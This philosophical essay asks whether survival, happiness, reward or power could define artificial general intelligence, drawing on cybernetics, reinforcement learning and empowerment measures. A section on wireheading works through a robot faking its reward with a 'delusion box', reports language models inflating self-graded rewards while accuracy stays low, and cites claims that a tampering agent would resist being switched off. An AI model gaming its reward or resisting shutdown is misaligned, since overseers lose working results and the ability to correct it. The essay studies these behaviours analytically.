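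Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, argued that "the purpose of a system is what it does." In *What is cybernetics?*, Beer (2002) recommended this slogan as a better starting point than anyone's good intentions. He complained about a car company that moved spare parts slowly between its garages. The company may have wanted to tie up less money in stock, but for a customer with a broken car it was a system for not supplying spare parts. Beer accepted that the observer supplies the purpose. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that the slogan leaves no room for failures or side effects. It implies that the purpose of a cancer hospital is to cure two-thirds of its patients, and that the purpose of New York's buses is to emit carbon dioxide.

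Suppose a mathematician uses contraception, has no children and has spent ten years failing to prove a theorem. On Aristotle's view, the mathematician's mind is for reasoning well, so ten years of good but unsuccessful reasoning might fulfil its purpose. On the selected-effect theory, it is for the things earlier brains did that helped people leave descendants, such as finding food and keeping track of allies. On Cummins's account, the answer depends on what we want to explain. The mathematician's memory has one role in the search for a proof and another in holding a grudge. Beer's slogan, that the purpose of a system is what it does, implies that the mathematician's mind is for producing failed proofs.

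Biologists can use more than one notion of function because they ask more than one kind of question. Godfrey-Smith resists merging these notions, remarking that "unity is not always a good thing." But anyone who wants to define AGI by the purpose of cognition has to say which notion they mean, because the purpose of the mathematician's mind depends on that choice.

### Four conditions

A purpose has to meet four conditions before we can use it to define AGI without referring to human work or abilities:

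- It is what human cognition is for, in a sense that the definition states.
- Success at it goes with intelligence, so that clearly more intelligent systems do better at it than clearly less intelligent ones.
- Someone can state it for a machine.
- It ranks systems without a list of human tasks.

A purpose can meet most of these and still be useless. Aristotle believed that the brain cools the blood. If he had been right, cooling would have been the purpose of human brains, and we could easily have defined that purpose for machines and ranked them by how well they achieved it. But refrigerators would have ranked well above people, because success at cooling isn't correlated with intelligence.

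The first condition mentions humans only to guide the choice of a purpose, and how someone reaches a definition is not part of the definition.

The purpose also has to be the same for every system. If we judged each system by its own purpose, a thermostat that kept a room at exactly 20 degrees would count as more intelligent than a mathematician who failed to prove a theorem.

### The case for survival and reproduction

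Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, reports that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. Natural selection would probably have shrunk an organ that uses so much energy if it had not helped people survive and have children. Klotz also cites a 2007 study by Sol and colleagues, who found lower death rates among bird species with relatively large brains. One explanation is that larger brains help birds cope with unfamiliar problems. On the selected-effect theory, then, survival and reproduction seem to be good candidates for the purpose of cognition.

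Selection keeps every adaptation because it contributes to reproduction, so reproduction doesn't distinguish cognition from other adaptations, such as teeth. The heart helped animals reproduce by pumping blood, and pumping blood is its function. Likewise, the selected-effect function of cognition is the particular thing it did that helped animals reproduce.

In a 1996 book, Godfrey-Smith proposed the *environmental complexity thesis*, which holds that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with complexity in its environment, meaning roughly the variety of conditions it has to cope with. Sea squirts fit this idea well. A larva uses its simple brain to swim about and find a place to settle. Once it has attached itself to a rock, it never has to find its way again, and it breaks down much of its nervous system. Klotz concludes that general intelligence is wasteful in a stable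 and predictable environment. If Godfrey-Smith is right, cognition exists because it helps organisms survive and reproduce, and it does this by handling variety.

W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics (the study of control in animals and machines), showed how to define survival for a machine. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), he described an organism's *essential variables*, such as body temperature and blood sugar, which must stay within certain limits for it to live. Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps them within those limits. Ashby built a machine, the homeostat, from four connected units, each with a moving needle. When a disturbance pushed a needle too far from the centre, the machine changed its own connections at random until all four needles settled again. It could recover even after Ashby reversed one of its connections.

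Some recent theories of function develop similar ideas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, on *organisational* theories a part has a function if it helps to maintain a system that in turn maintains the part. For example, the heart circulates the blood that brings it oxygen. These theories don't refer to natural selection, so a machine that repaired and refuelled itself could have functions in the same sense as an animal. Karl Friston's free-energy principle goes further and describes staying alive as a kind of prediction.

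Kevin Warwick, a British engineer, defined intelligence as the mental ability to sustain successful life. This definition doesn't mention humans, but it is vague in two places. The word "mental" excludes a tortoise's shell, which also sustains life, but applying the definition requires already knowing which abilities are mental. The definition also sets no standard for success. If success means living a long time or leaving many descendants, some very simple organisms are extremely successful.

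### Bacteria, horseshoe crabs and contraception

Legg and Hutter raise this problem when they discuss how to check an intelligence test for animals. Psychologists can check a test for children by seeing whether it predicts how well they do at school, but animals have no obvious equivalent. Legg and Hutter write that if survival or the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes in good conditions, so a single bacterium could have about a billion descendants after ten hours.

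A defender of survival could reply that bacteria owe their success to their chemistry, and that we should count only the survival that cognition adds. We could compare how long an animal lives when it behaves normally with how long it would live if it moved at random. A person who moved at random would die within days, so cognition accounts for nearly all of a human lifespan. But a housefly that moved at random would also die quickly, so this measure would rate flies and humans roughly equally. It shows how much an animal depends on its cognition rather than how good that cognition is. Counting the extra years instead of the proportion would not help, because giant tortoises would then score higher than most people.

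Klotz questions the common assumption that general intelligence is extremely valuable by considering survival over much longer periods. Horseshoe crabs have existed for over 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria for at least 2.7 billion. Neither has anything like general intelligence. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, about 76% of species died out. The survivors tended to be small, eat many kinds of food, and live in burrows or in water. Mammals' brains grew larger only afterwards. Klotz also cites a 2016 study by Gonzalez-Voyer and colleagues, which found that mammals with larger brains are at greater risk of extinction because large brains mean longer pregnancies, later weaning and smaller litters.

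Together with the finding about birds, this suggests that a large brain can help an individual survive while making its species more likely to die out. Survival and reproduction can also conflict. Cummins mentions that some salmon die from reproducing. A definition based on survival would therefore have to specify whether individuals, genes or species must survive, and for how long.

Some of Klotz's comparisons are unfair to humans. *Homo sapiens* is one species, while horseshoe crabs are a group of species, none of which is close to 450 million years old. All living things probably descend from the same early organisms, so our line of ancestors is as old as any bacterium's. The mass extinctions are also weak evidence about general intelligence, because no animal that lived through one had intelligence like ours. Klotz considers the objection that a more intelligent species might have anticipated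 an asteroid, and replies that this is speculation about a level of intelligence that has never faced such a test.

Even if the comparisons are weak, Klotz's hypothesis raises a problem for the definition. The hypothesis is that general intelligence may be bad for survival in the long run, because a species that can build nuclear weapons or engineer viruses can destroy itself. This may be false, but it is coherent, and evidence could count for or against it. If "intelligent" meant "good at surviving," the hypothesis would contradict itself. We must therefore mean something else by intelligence, even if intelligence usually helps a species survive.

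Reproduction has a further problem as a candidate for the purpose of human cognition. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides argued in the early 1990s that organisms carry out their adaptations rather than pursue fitness, which is roughly the number of descendants they leave. People evolved a desire for sex and an affection for children because these led to descendants in the past, but they did not evolve a general desire to have as many descendants as possible. Contraception lets people satisfy the desire for sex without having children. A couple who decide against children and use contraception successfully for thirty years have planned well, yet they would score zero if their cognition were judged by reproduction.

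A defender could reply that contraception is too recent to count, and that we should measure reproduction in the conditions in which human minds evolved. This helps explain what cognition is for, since selected-effect functions depend on the past anyway. But the definition would then rely on the habitat of early humans, and reproductive success there is no measure of a computer's intelligence.

### A bacterium, a human and a theorem prover

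The four conditions are easier to apply to particular systems. We can compare a bacterium that swims towards food, an ordinary adult human, and a machine that only proves difficult theorems.

| Question | Bacterium | Human | Theorem-proving machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are survival and reproduction what its cognition is for? | Yes, in a loose sense, if steering towards food counts as cognition | Yes, in the loose sense that they explain why selection kept it | No, its designers made it to prove theorems |
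| Does its success at them match its intelligence? | No, it has enormous success and very little intelligence | Only partly, since intelligent people often choose to have no children | No, it proves theorems but does nothing to preserve or copy itself |
| Can we state them for this system? | Yes, by counting its descendants | Yes, by recording lifespan and counting children | Only after deciding what counts as the same machine or as its offspring |
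| Do they rank it without a list of human tasks? | Yes, near the top | Yes, below the bacterium | Yes, but its rank depends on whether people want to keep it |

The ranking fails mainly because success at survival and reproduction doesn't correlate with intelligence. It avoids human tasks, but it puts the bacterium first and gives the theorem prover almost no credit for what it can do. A backup battery and a program that copied its files to other computers would raise the prover's score, but it would not prove any more theorems.

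Defining a machine's intelligence by its survival or reproduction can bring humans back into the definition. A machine survives if its owners pay for the electricity, and it reproduces if other people want copies. By this standard, a screensaver with ten million copies would be far more intelligent than a theorem prover that runs in one laboratory, even though the number of copies mostly measures what people like.

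It is also unclear what survival would mean for the machine. Its owners might replace every processor while the program kept running, or delete the program and restore it from a backup a year later. Ashby's approach would let us choose essential variables, such as processor temperature, and require the machine to keep them within limits. But a fan with a thermostat can do that without making the machine any better at mathematics.

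### Survival in many environments

A natural repair is to require survival in many different environments. Klotz describes how people spread from the African savannah to deserts, tundra, tropical forests and oceanic islands with the help of clothing, shelter, agriculture and navigation. If pᵢ is the probability that a system survives for a year in environment i, its score over n environments could be the average, (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n.

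Toughness can still produce a high score. *Deinococcus radiodurans*, a bacterium that Klotz mentions, can survive radiation, drying out and a vacuum that would destroy almost any other cell, and it does so without working anything out. A boulder would score even higher if its persistence counted as survival.

To exclude toughness, we need environments in which a system has to do different things to survive. Imagine many sealed rooms with four levers each. Each day one lever delivers food, according to a rule that differs from room to room. After a week in which mistakes have no consequences, an agent has to pull the right lever ten days in a row or starve. An agent that guesses will succeed about once in a million attempts, since 4¹⁰ is 1,048,576. An agent that survives in most of the rooms must be able to discover many different rules.

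If we replaced the food with points that don't affect survival, and the agents tried to get them, the same agents would succeed because they would have to discover the same rules. If we kept the food but made the same lever work every day in every room, a simple device that always pulled that lever would survive as well as a person. The agents' ranking therefore depends on the variety of the rooms, and survival is only one of many goals we could score. The repaired definition, like Legg and Hutter's, is about success across a range of environments.

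Godfrey-Smith's thesis leads to a similar result. If cognition is for dealing with environmental complexity, a system's cognition is better when it can deal with more kinds of complexity. This is a promising connection between the purpose of human cognition and general intelligence, but it makes breadth the measure rather than survival. Survival is still a convenient measure for animals, which mostly try to stay alive without being told to, but a machine might not try to.

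### Intelligence with other goals

Building any single goal into the definition of intelligence conflicts with the *orthogonality thesis*, philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's best-known example is a machine far more intelligent than people whose only final goal is to make paperclips. People can also use their intelligence for goals other than survival. For example, a prisoner might work out a brilliant escape plan that frees everyone else but requires the prisoner to stay behind and die.

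If the thesis is true, intelligence can't be defined as success at one final goal, because a brilliant agent could have a different goal and fail at that one. The prisoner's plan would count as a failure of intelligence under a definition based on survival. A definition based on happiness or power would be wrong in the same way for an agent that wanted neither.

Chess programs support a modest version of the thesis. Many of them search through possible moves and score each resulting position. If a programmer reverses the sign of the scores, the same search will look just as far ahead, but for ways to lose. This doesn't prove the thesis for minds in general, since a person's goals may be much harder to separate from what they know and how they think.

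Some critics of the thesis think that intelligence includes knowing what is worth wanting, so a machine that turned everything into paperclips would lack an important part of it. Aristotle had a similar view of practical wisdom. But he also had a separate word, usually translated as "cleverness," for the ability to achieve whatever goal one has, and he thought that bad people could have it too. Someone could define AGI as an artificial version of either, but a definition based on wisdom would need an account of which goals are good, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about intelligence.

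Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, objects for a different reason, which is that Legg and Hutter's definition treats intelligence as separable from goals and so endorses the orthogonality thesis. He thinks we shouldn't separate them, because the success of software depends on the hardware that runs it and on its surroundings, including the people who decide whether it has succeeded. A body also implies certain goals. For example, a robot with a battery has to recharge it. Bennett therefore considers the software, body and environment together and, like Beer, treats the purpose of a system as what it does.

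Bodies influence goals, but this doesn't make any one goal part of intelligence. Two robots with identical bodies would both need to recharge, yet one could use the energy to collect litter and the other to scatter it. Bennett compares the intelligence of systems by the range of tasks they can complete, not by survival, so his alternative to the orthogonality thesis also relies on breadth.

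## Could happiness or reward be what intelligence serves?

Happiness may be a better candidate than survival or reproduction for what human cognition serves. People often decide against having children, and a few die for a cause, but hardly anyone seeks unhappiness for its own sake. Aristotle argued that we want money for what it brings but want *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness," for itself alone. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, wrote in the eighteenth century that nature had placed humanity under "two sovereign masters, pain and pleasure." John Stuart Mill later argued that people desire other things only as parts of happiness or as means to it.

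Aristotle used "happiness" (eudaimonia) to mean living well, while Bentham and Mill were *hedonists*, who identify happiness with pleasure and the absence of pain. Suppose a shop owner is delighted every day because the staff hide the fact that they are robbing the business. The owner is happy in the hedonists' sense but isn't living well. Living well includes reasoning well, so using it to define intelligence is as circular as using Aristotle's account of the human function. A definition based on pleasure avoids this circularity.

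### The experience machine

The standard objection to hedonism comes from Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone using it would believe they were writing a great novel or making friends while floating in a tank with electrodes attached to their brain. Nozick expected most of us to refuse to plug in for life, because we want to write the novel, not just feel as if we had. If so, we don't aim only at feeling good.

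Hedonists can reply that people refuse because they prefer what they are used to. In experiments published in 2010, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked participants to imagine learning that they had been in such a machine all along, and about half chose to stay. This weakens Nozick's objection but doesn't establish hedonism, since the other half were willing to give up a familiar life for an unknown one that was real.

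The experience machine is a problem for defining intelligence as success at being happy, even if hedonists are right that happiness is the only thing good in itself. A brilliant novelist and someone who could barely write a letter would be equally happy in the machine, so the definition would make them equally intelligent once they plugged in.

### A signal that adapts

Evolutionary theories treat happiness as a means of guiding behaviour. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, model it as a measuring tool that a person uses to compare possible actions. In their model, happiness has a maximum and a minimum, and people can't tell two options apart if the expected happiness from each is too similar.

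Suppose a forager's happiness ranges from 0 to 1, and the forager can't detect differences smaller than 0.05. One grove yields about 40 fruits a day and another about 60. If happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 1,000 fruits, the groves would give happiness of about 0.04 and 0.06, which would feel the same. Now suppose happiness jumps from 0 to 1 at 50 fruits, and the first grove yields more than that on 30% of days and the second on 70%. Expected happiness is then 0.3 for the first grove and 0.7 for the second, so the forager can easily choose the better one.

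If the forager moved to a valley where the groves yielded 400 and 600 fruits, a jump at 50 would not help the forager choose between them, because both would give nearly maximum happiness. The jump would have to move to about 500. Rayo and Becker prove that, under their assumptions, the best happiness function has a single jump. Its position should depend on what the person can expect to achieve, based on their own past results and those of their peers. This would explain why people get used to a higher income and why they care what their neighbours earn.

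Real feelings are not all-or-nothing, and the model describes what would have worked best for hunter-gatherers, so it may not fit people today exactly. But its main prediction matches a familiar pattern, which *Hedonic Capital* describes as people's tendency to "recover from bad life events and get used to good ones." This makes happiness a poor measure of ability. An expert forager who expects 600 fruits and a clumsy one who expects 60 could be equally happy on average.

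Burnham and Phelan (2023) go further in *Biological welfare economics*, arguing that natural selection shaped all human emotions solely to make people behave in ways that increase their reproductive success. A hedonist could accept this and still say that people aim at happiness, since what evolution used a feeling for doesn't determine what anyone wants. But if happiness exists to guide behaviour towards some other end, producing the feeling directly would not achieve that end, just as rewiring a car's fuel gauge to read "full" would not add fuel.

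### Reward as a way to state goals

Reward guides behaviour as happiness does, but it is only a number, so a machine can receive it without feeling anything. Richard Sutton is a pioneer of *reinforcement learning*, the study of agents that learn by trial and error to obtain more reward. His *reward hypothesis* is that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximising the expected total of a single number that an agent receives over time. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, a common version of this total is

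r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, for example, a reward of 10 one step later counts as 9.

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes the more ambitious suggestion that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward, and that pursuing even a simple reward in a complex world could produce them. One example is an agent that gets a point for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to recognise pebbles, understand tides, persuade people to help and eventually build a pebble-collecting corporation. The paper argues that general intelligence could arise this way from one reward in one sufficiently rich environment.

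Their best evidence is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing. It learned openings, tactics and how to balance attack and defence without a separate reward for each. The same method produced different abilities in chess. Silver and colleagues acknowledge that these games are far narrower than the environments animals face, and they don't guarantee how quickly an agent would learn in a richer one. *Agent-centric learning* (2025) argues that maximising external reward alone doesn't lead an agent to develop internal representations that generalise to open-ended problems.

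Even if Silver and colleagues are right about how to build AGI, their argument doesn't define it. The pebble collector would have the same reward in a sealed room with ten pebbles on the floor, but it would only need to pick them up. It needed so many abilities before because its environment had beaches, tides and people. Silver and colleagues also think that many different rewards would produce similar abilities in a rich environment. If rewards based on hunger, cleanliness or pebbles could all produce intelligence, none of them can define it.

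### Which goals can a reward express?

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when the reward hypothesis is true. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles on those histories. They then prove that a reward depending only on the latest observation and action can express these preferences if and only if they meet five conditions:

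| Condition | What it requires | Preferences that break it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Having no view on how justice compares with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea |
| Independence | Mixing both options with the same chance of a third outcome doesn't change which is better | Maximising deliveries subject to a limit on average breakages |
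| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Refusing any risk of a death, however small, to save time |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the difference in their value by a fixed factor between 0 and 1 | Wanting the second lamp to be a different colour from the first |

The fifth condition lets us calculate value one step at a time. If a history starts with step t and continues with h, its value is u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h), where r(t) is the reward for the first step and γ(t) is the discount applied to the value of h.

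A sensible goal can break independence. Suppose a courier wants to make as many deliveries as possible while averaging no more than one breakage a day. A careful route produces 10 deliveries and 1 breakage a day, and a fast route produces 20 deliveries and 2 breakages. The fast route exceeds the limit, so the courier has to prefer the careful one. But if a coin toss decides each day whether the courier works or rests, the careful route averages 5 deliveries and 0.5 breakages, and the fast route averages 10 deliveries and 1 breakage. Both are now within the limit, so the courier prefers the fast route.

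Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks that no reward can express if it depends only on the current state and action. One is to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The same difficulty arises for a robot that visits two rooms each evening and has to light one red and the other blue, in either order. Let R₁ and B₁ be its rewards for red and blue in the first room, and R₂ and B₂ its rewards in the second. The two correct choices earn R₁ + B₂ and B₁ + R₂, and the two wrong ones earn R₁ + R₂ and B₁ + B₂. The rewards for the two correct choices add up to the same total as the rewards for the two wrong ones, so the correct choices can't both earn more than both of the wrong ones.

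This problem disappears if the state includes the colour of the first lamp, because the reward for the second can then depend on it. But Abel and colleagues also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even when no single reward works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know which environment an agent will be in before writing its reward.

Vamplew and other critics of Silver and colleagues argue that a single number can't account for some aspects of biological and computational intelligence, and that agents need several separate objectives. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) repeats this objection to defining intelligence as optimising reward. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that living things break two of the five conditions, completeness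 and independence. They say that evolution breaks completeness because organisms as different as grass and grasshoppers can't be ranked on a common scale. This isn't very convincing as an objection to reward, since the condition applies to one agent's preferences, not to comparisons between organisms. Their argument about independence is better, because an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk of death below a limit has a goal like the courier's.

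These are real exceptions, but a definition of intelligence could allow for many of them by expressing reward as several numbers instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that rewards of this kind can pick out any set of deterministic policies, including those for the two lamps. The bigger problem for a definition based on reward is that an agent can cheat, as the vacuum cleaner did when it tipped out its own dust.

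### Sorting parcels or setting the reward

In the 1950s James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats would repeatedly press a lever to stimulate certain areas of their own brains. Researchers now call it *wireheading* when an agent interferes with its own reward instead of doing what the reward is for. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied this with an imaginary device called a delusion box. The box sits between an agent and the rest of its environment, and the agent can program it to change anything the agent observes, including its reward.

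Suppose a warehouse robot earns an average reward of 0.6 a minute for sorting parcels, out of a maximum of 1. It could instead program the box to report a reward of 1 every minute. In an eight-hour shift, it would earn 288 by sorting, or 480 by using the box and sorting no parcels. No agent, however intelligent, could earn more than 480.

If the robot is unsure whether the box exists and thinks the probability is P, trying the box is worth at least P a minute. Sorting is worth at most 0.6P + (1 − P), assuming it would earn the maximum reward if there were no box. Trying the box is therefore better whenever P is greater than 1/(2 − 0.6), or about 0.71. Intelligence might help the robot discover the box, but the robot needs very little intelligence to keep using it.

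Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, produced a similar result with real systems. They trained two small language models on several tasks, sometimes rewarding a model with the grade it gave its own answer. When Llama-3.1-8B graded its own summaries, its reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With an outside grade as the reward, both were about 0.20. The other model still reached an accuracy of 0.75 in arithmetic while inflating its own grades, so an agent can learn a task and also cheat.

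Agents can also tamper with a reward when doing so earns them less. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a simple simulated world. The agents also received a reward for relieving needs that built up over time, like hunger. When they could reset these needs directly, they learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 when they could not. But relieving needs could never earn more than 0.75 in one attempt, and on every layout Metoyer checked, some way of reaching the goal earned more. The agents that reset their needs therefore failed to maximise their reward as well as to learn the task, so a measure based on total reward would correctly give them a low score, though it would give the self-grading model a very high one.

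A defender of reward could say that it takes intelligence to keep a delusion box running. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an advanced agent that tampered with its reward would try to stop people from turning it off. Ring and Orseau likewise find that, when the environment can alter an agent's code, a reward-maximising agent with a delusion box behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, under some simplifying conditions. But survival might require great ability in a dangerous world and would require almost none in a locked basement with a reliable power supply.

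We could try to prevent tampering by basing the agent's goal on the state of the world rather than on the signal it receives. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* recommends this approach, in which an agent judges outcomes with its model of the environment. The robot would then predict that using the box would leave the parcels unsorted. This seems a sensible repair, though it depends on an accurate model. But someone still has to choose sorted parcels as the goal, and the robot's success would then mainly show how good it is at sorting parcels.

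### Reward without a particular goal

Happiness does not meet the four conditions for a purpose that could define AGI well. It seems to guide cognition rather than be its purpose, and because happiness adapts to circumstances, more intelligent people aren't necessarily happier. We also don't know how to tell whether a machine feels pleasure. Ranking systems by happiness would not require a list of human tasks, but it would not measure their intelligence.

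It is easy to specify a reward for a machine, but only because we can reward almost anything. A boulder would earn the maximum if the reward were for staying still, so high reward doesn't necessarily indicate intelligence. Saying that human cognition maximises reward doesn't identify the purpose of cognition, since survival, happiness and pebble collecting can all be written as rewards. The reward hypothesis doesn't mention human tasks, but we can't rank systems until someone chooses a reward and an environment, and people usually choose tasks they care about.

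As with survival, the remedy is to test agents in many different environments. The boulder would fail in any environment where it had to move, and a robot that could only use a delusion box would fail in any environment without one. Reward can provide the score in each environment, as it does in Legg and Hutter's measure, but someone still has to choose the environments.

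## Could power be what intelligence serves?

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes defined a person's power as their "present means to obtain some future apparent good." Money, friends and reputation all count, because people can use them for many purposes. Hobbes thought that people never stop wanting more power, since they can't be sure of keeping what they have without acquiring more. Power seems to have an advantage over happiness or any particular reward as a candidate for what intelligence serves, because we can often tell that someone has gained power without knowing what they want to do with it.

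Hobbes treated power as a means, while Friedrich Nietzsche treated it more like an end. Nietzsche wrote in the 1880s that life itself is "will to power" and that self-preservation is only one result of that will. On his view, power would be a purpose of cognition in its own right. On Hobbes's view, we might still define intelligence as the ability to gain power, provided that power helps with nearly every goal.

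Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis* supports that condition. It holds that some things would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. For example, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to cure malaria both need electricity, and both will fail if someone switches them off. The thesis is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because agents with different final goals can need the same means.

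### Counting what an agent can do

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed measuring an agent's power by its empowerment, the amount of influence, in bits, that its actions can have on what it later observes. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) introduce the idea in *Empowerment* by asking whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even with no bottle to open, because owning one prepares them for more situations.

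The definition comes from the theory of communication, where a channel's *capacity* is the most information that a sender can reliably get through it. Here the agent's action, A, is the message sent, and its next observation, S′, is the message received:

empowerment = max I(A; S′), where I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′|A)

H(S′) is the uncertainty about the next observation, and H(S′|A) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the action. The difference is how much we learn about the observation from knowing the action. We take the maximum over all the probability distributions from which the agent could draw its actions.

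When each action has only one possible outcome, H(S′|A) is zero, and empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can produce. Suppose an agent on a grid can see its own position and has five actions: move north, south, east or west, or stay put. If a wall blocks its move, it stays where it is.

| Where the agent is | Different outcomes | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
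| An open square | 5 | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits |
| A corner | 3, since two of the moves hit walls | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits |
| A locked cell one square wide | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

Unreliable actions reduce empowerment. A lift with an "up" button and a "down" button gives its passenger 1 bit of empowerment. If faulty wiring sends the lift the wrong way one time in ten, this falls to about 0.53 bits.

An agent's empowerment also depends on how many steps we look ahead. An agent in the middle of a sealed room three squares wide has the same one-step empowerment as an agent on an open plain. Over five steps, the agent in the room can reach 9 squares (3.17 bits) and the agent on the plain can reach 61 (5.93 bits). In a maze of 100 squares that Klyubin and colleagues studied, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or about 11 to 46 reachable squares. But over 100 steps an agent could reach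 every square from any starting point, so all positions would score the same. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods," because an all-powerful agent has no reason to prefer one position to another.

We can calculate empowerment for very different systems without a list of human tasks. Salge and colleagues say the same formula could cover money in a bank account, a chimpanzee's social status and the sugar around a bacterium.

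### A brilliant planner in a locked cell

A poor planner on an open square has 2.32 bits of empowerment, while a brilliant planner in the locked cell has none. If they swap places, their scores swap too. Empowerment therefore fails the condition that success at a purpose should go with intelligence.

The formula has this result because it uses the best distribution of actions, whether or not the agent would find it. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) applies empowerment to people and describes the maximisation as a way to score a state, "not a model of what the human will do." *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the connection between an agent's body and its environment.

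Power in human societies also depends heavily on position. The forum post *the mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that people are powerful mainly because others trust them or accept their authority. An American president has power because hundreds of millions of people consider the government legitimate, and the next president will get most of that power on taking office.

We could try to include the agent's skill by asking what it knows it can do. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes *objective* empowerment, which uses the environment's real behaviour, from *subjective* empowerment, which uses the agent's beliefs about it. A prisoner who had worked out how to pick the lock would have more subjective empowerment than a cellmate who hadn't. But a prisoner who wrongly believed that every door was open would have even more.

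A better fix is to start both planners in the same cell and measure their empowerment an hour later. This tests skill, but only at gaining empowerment. A prisoner who plans everyone else's escape and stays behind would score zero, despite having the best plan. Salge and colleagues acknowledge that a program that maximises empowerment won't seek a goal if reaching it would leave the program with few options.

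Empowerment also leaves out how an agent responds to what it observes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) measures this with *plasticity*, which is how much an agent's observations influence its actions. A machine that repeats a fixed routine has no plasticity, however much it changes its surroundings. Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment. When Alice and Bob play poker, for example, Alice's influence on Bob's play is both her empowerment and his plasticity.

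They also prove that an agent can't maximize both over the same period. One of their examples is a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the first room, the light changes at random whatever the mouse does, so the mouse has the most to learn from it and no control over it. In the last room, the lever controls the light completely, so the light tells the mouse nothing new.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some empowerment and some plasticity. This is a plausible account of agency, but it doesn't measure how intelligent the agent is. For example, a parrot that repeats every word it hears has plenty of plasticity. In a fully deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity by their definition, even one that learns to escape a maze.

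### Forces that keep futures open

Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a connection between intelligence and physics. They considered all the paths a physical system might take over a period of time and measured how varied these were, a quantity called *causal path entropy*. They then simulated a force that pushes the system towards states from which its possible futures are more varied:

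F = T∇S

S is the path entropy, ∇S points in the direction in which it rises fastest, and T sets the strength of the force.

Physics Today's *simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* describes simulations by Wissner-Gross and Freer in which objects reached goals that nobody had programmed. A particle in a box moved to the centre, and a pendulum hanging from a sliding pivot swung up and balanced upside down. Wissner-Gross and Freer also simulated simple versions of two animal intelligence tests. In one, a disc used a second disc to free a third from a tube, which they compared to tool use. In the other, two discs acted together to obtain an object, which they compared to social cooperation.

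Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, objected that the theory doesn't predict the simplest of these results. The entropy of a path is the sum of the uncertainty that random jolts add at each moment. In the published examples the jolts are equally strong everywhere, so every starting point has the same path entropy. Since the entropy doesn't rise in any direction, the force is zero. Walls don't change this, because a path that bounces elastically is the mirror image of one that would have continued. Kappen allowed that the tool and cooperation results might have an explanation if part of the system was hidden, but Wissner-Gross and Freer had not mentioned this requirement. Canessa (2013), in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, called their central claim "only partially true."

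Even if the physics could be repaired, having many possible futures is different from having power. A raft in rapids might end up in any of a thousand places, but its passengers can't choose which. Empowerment handles this case better because it subtracts the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once we know the action.

### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent each goal as a reward function, R, which assigns a reward to every state of the environment. The power of a state s, which they write in capitals, is

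POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the largest expected total of discounted reward that an agent starting in s could get under R, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for starting in s, which the agent can't affect. The fraction puts the result on the same scale as the reward for a single step.

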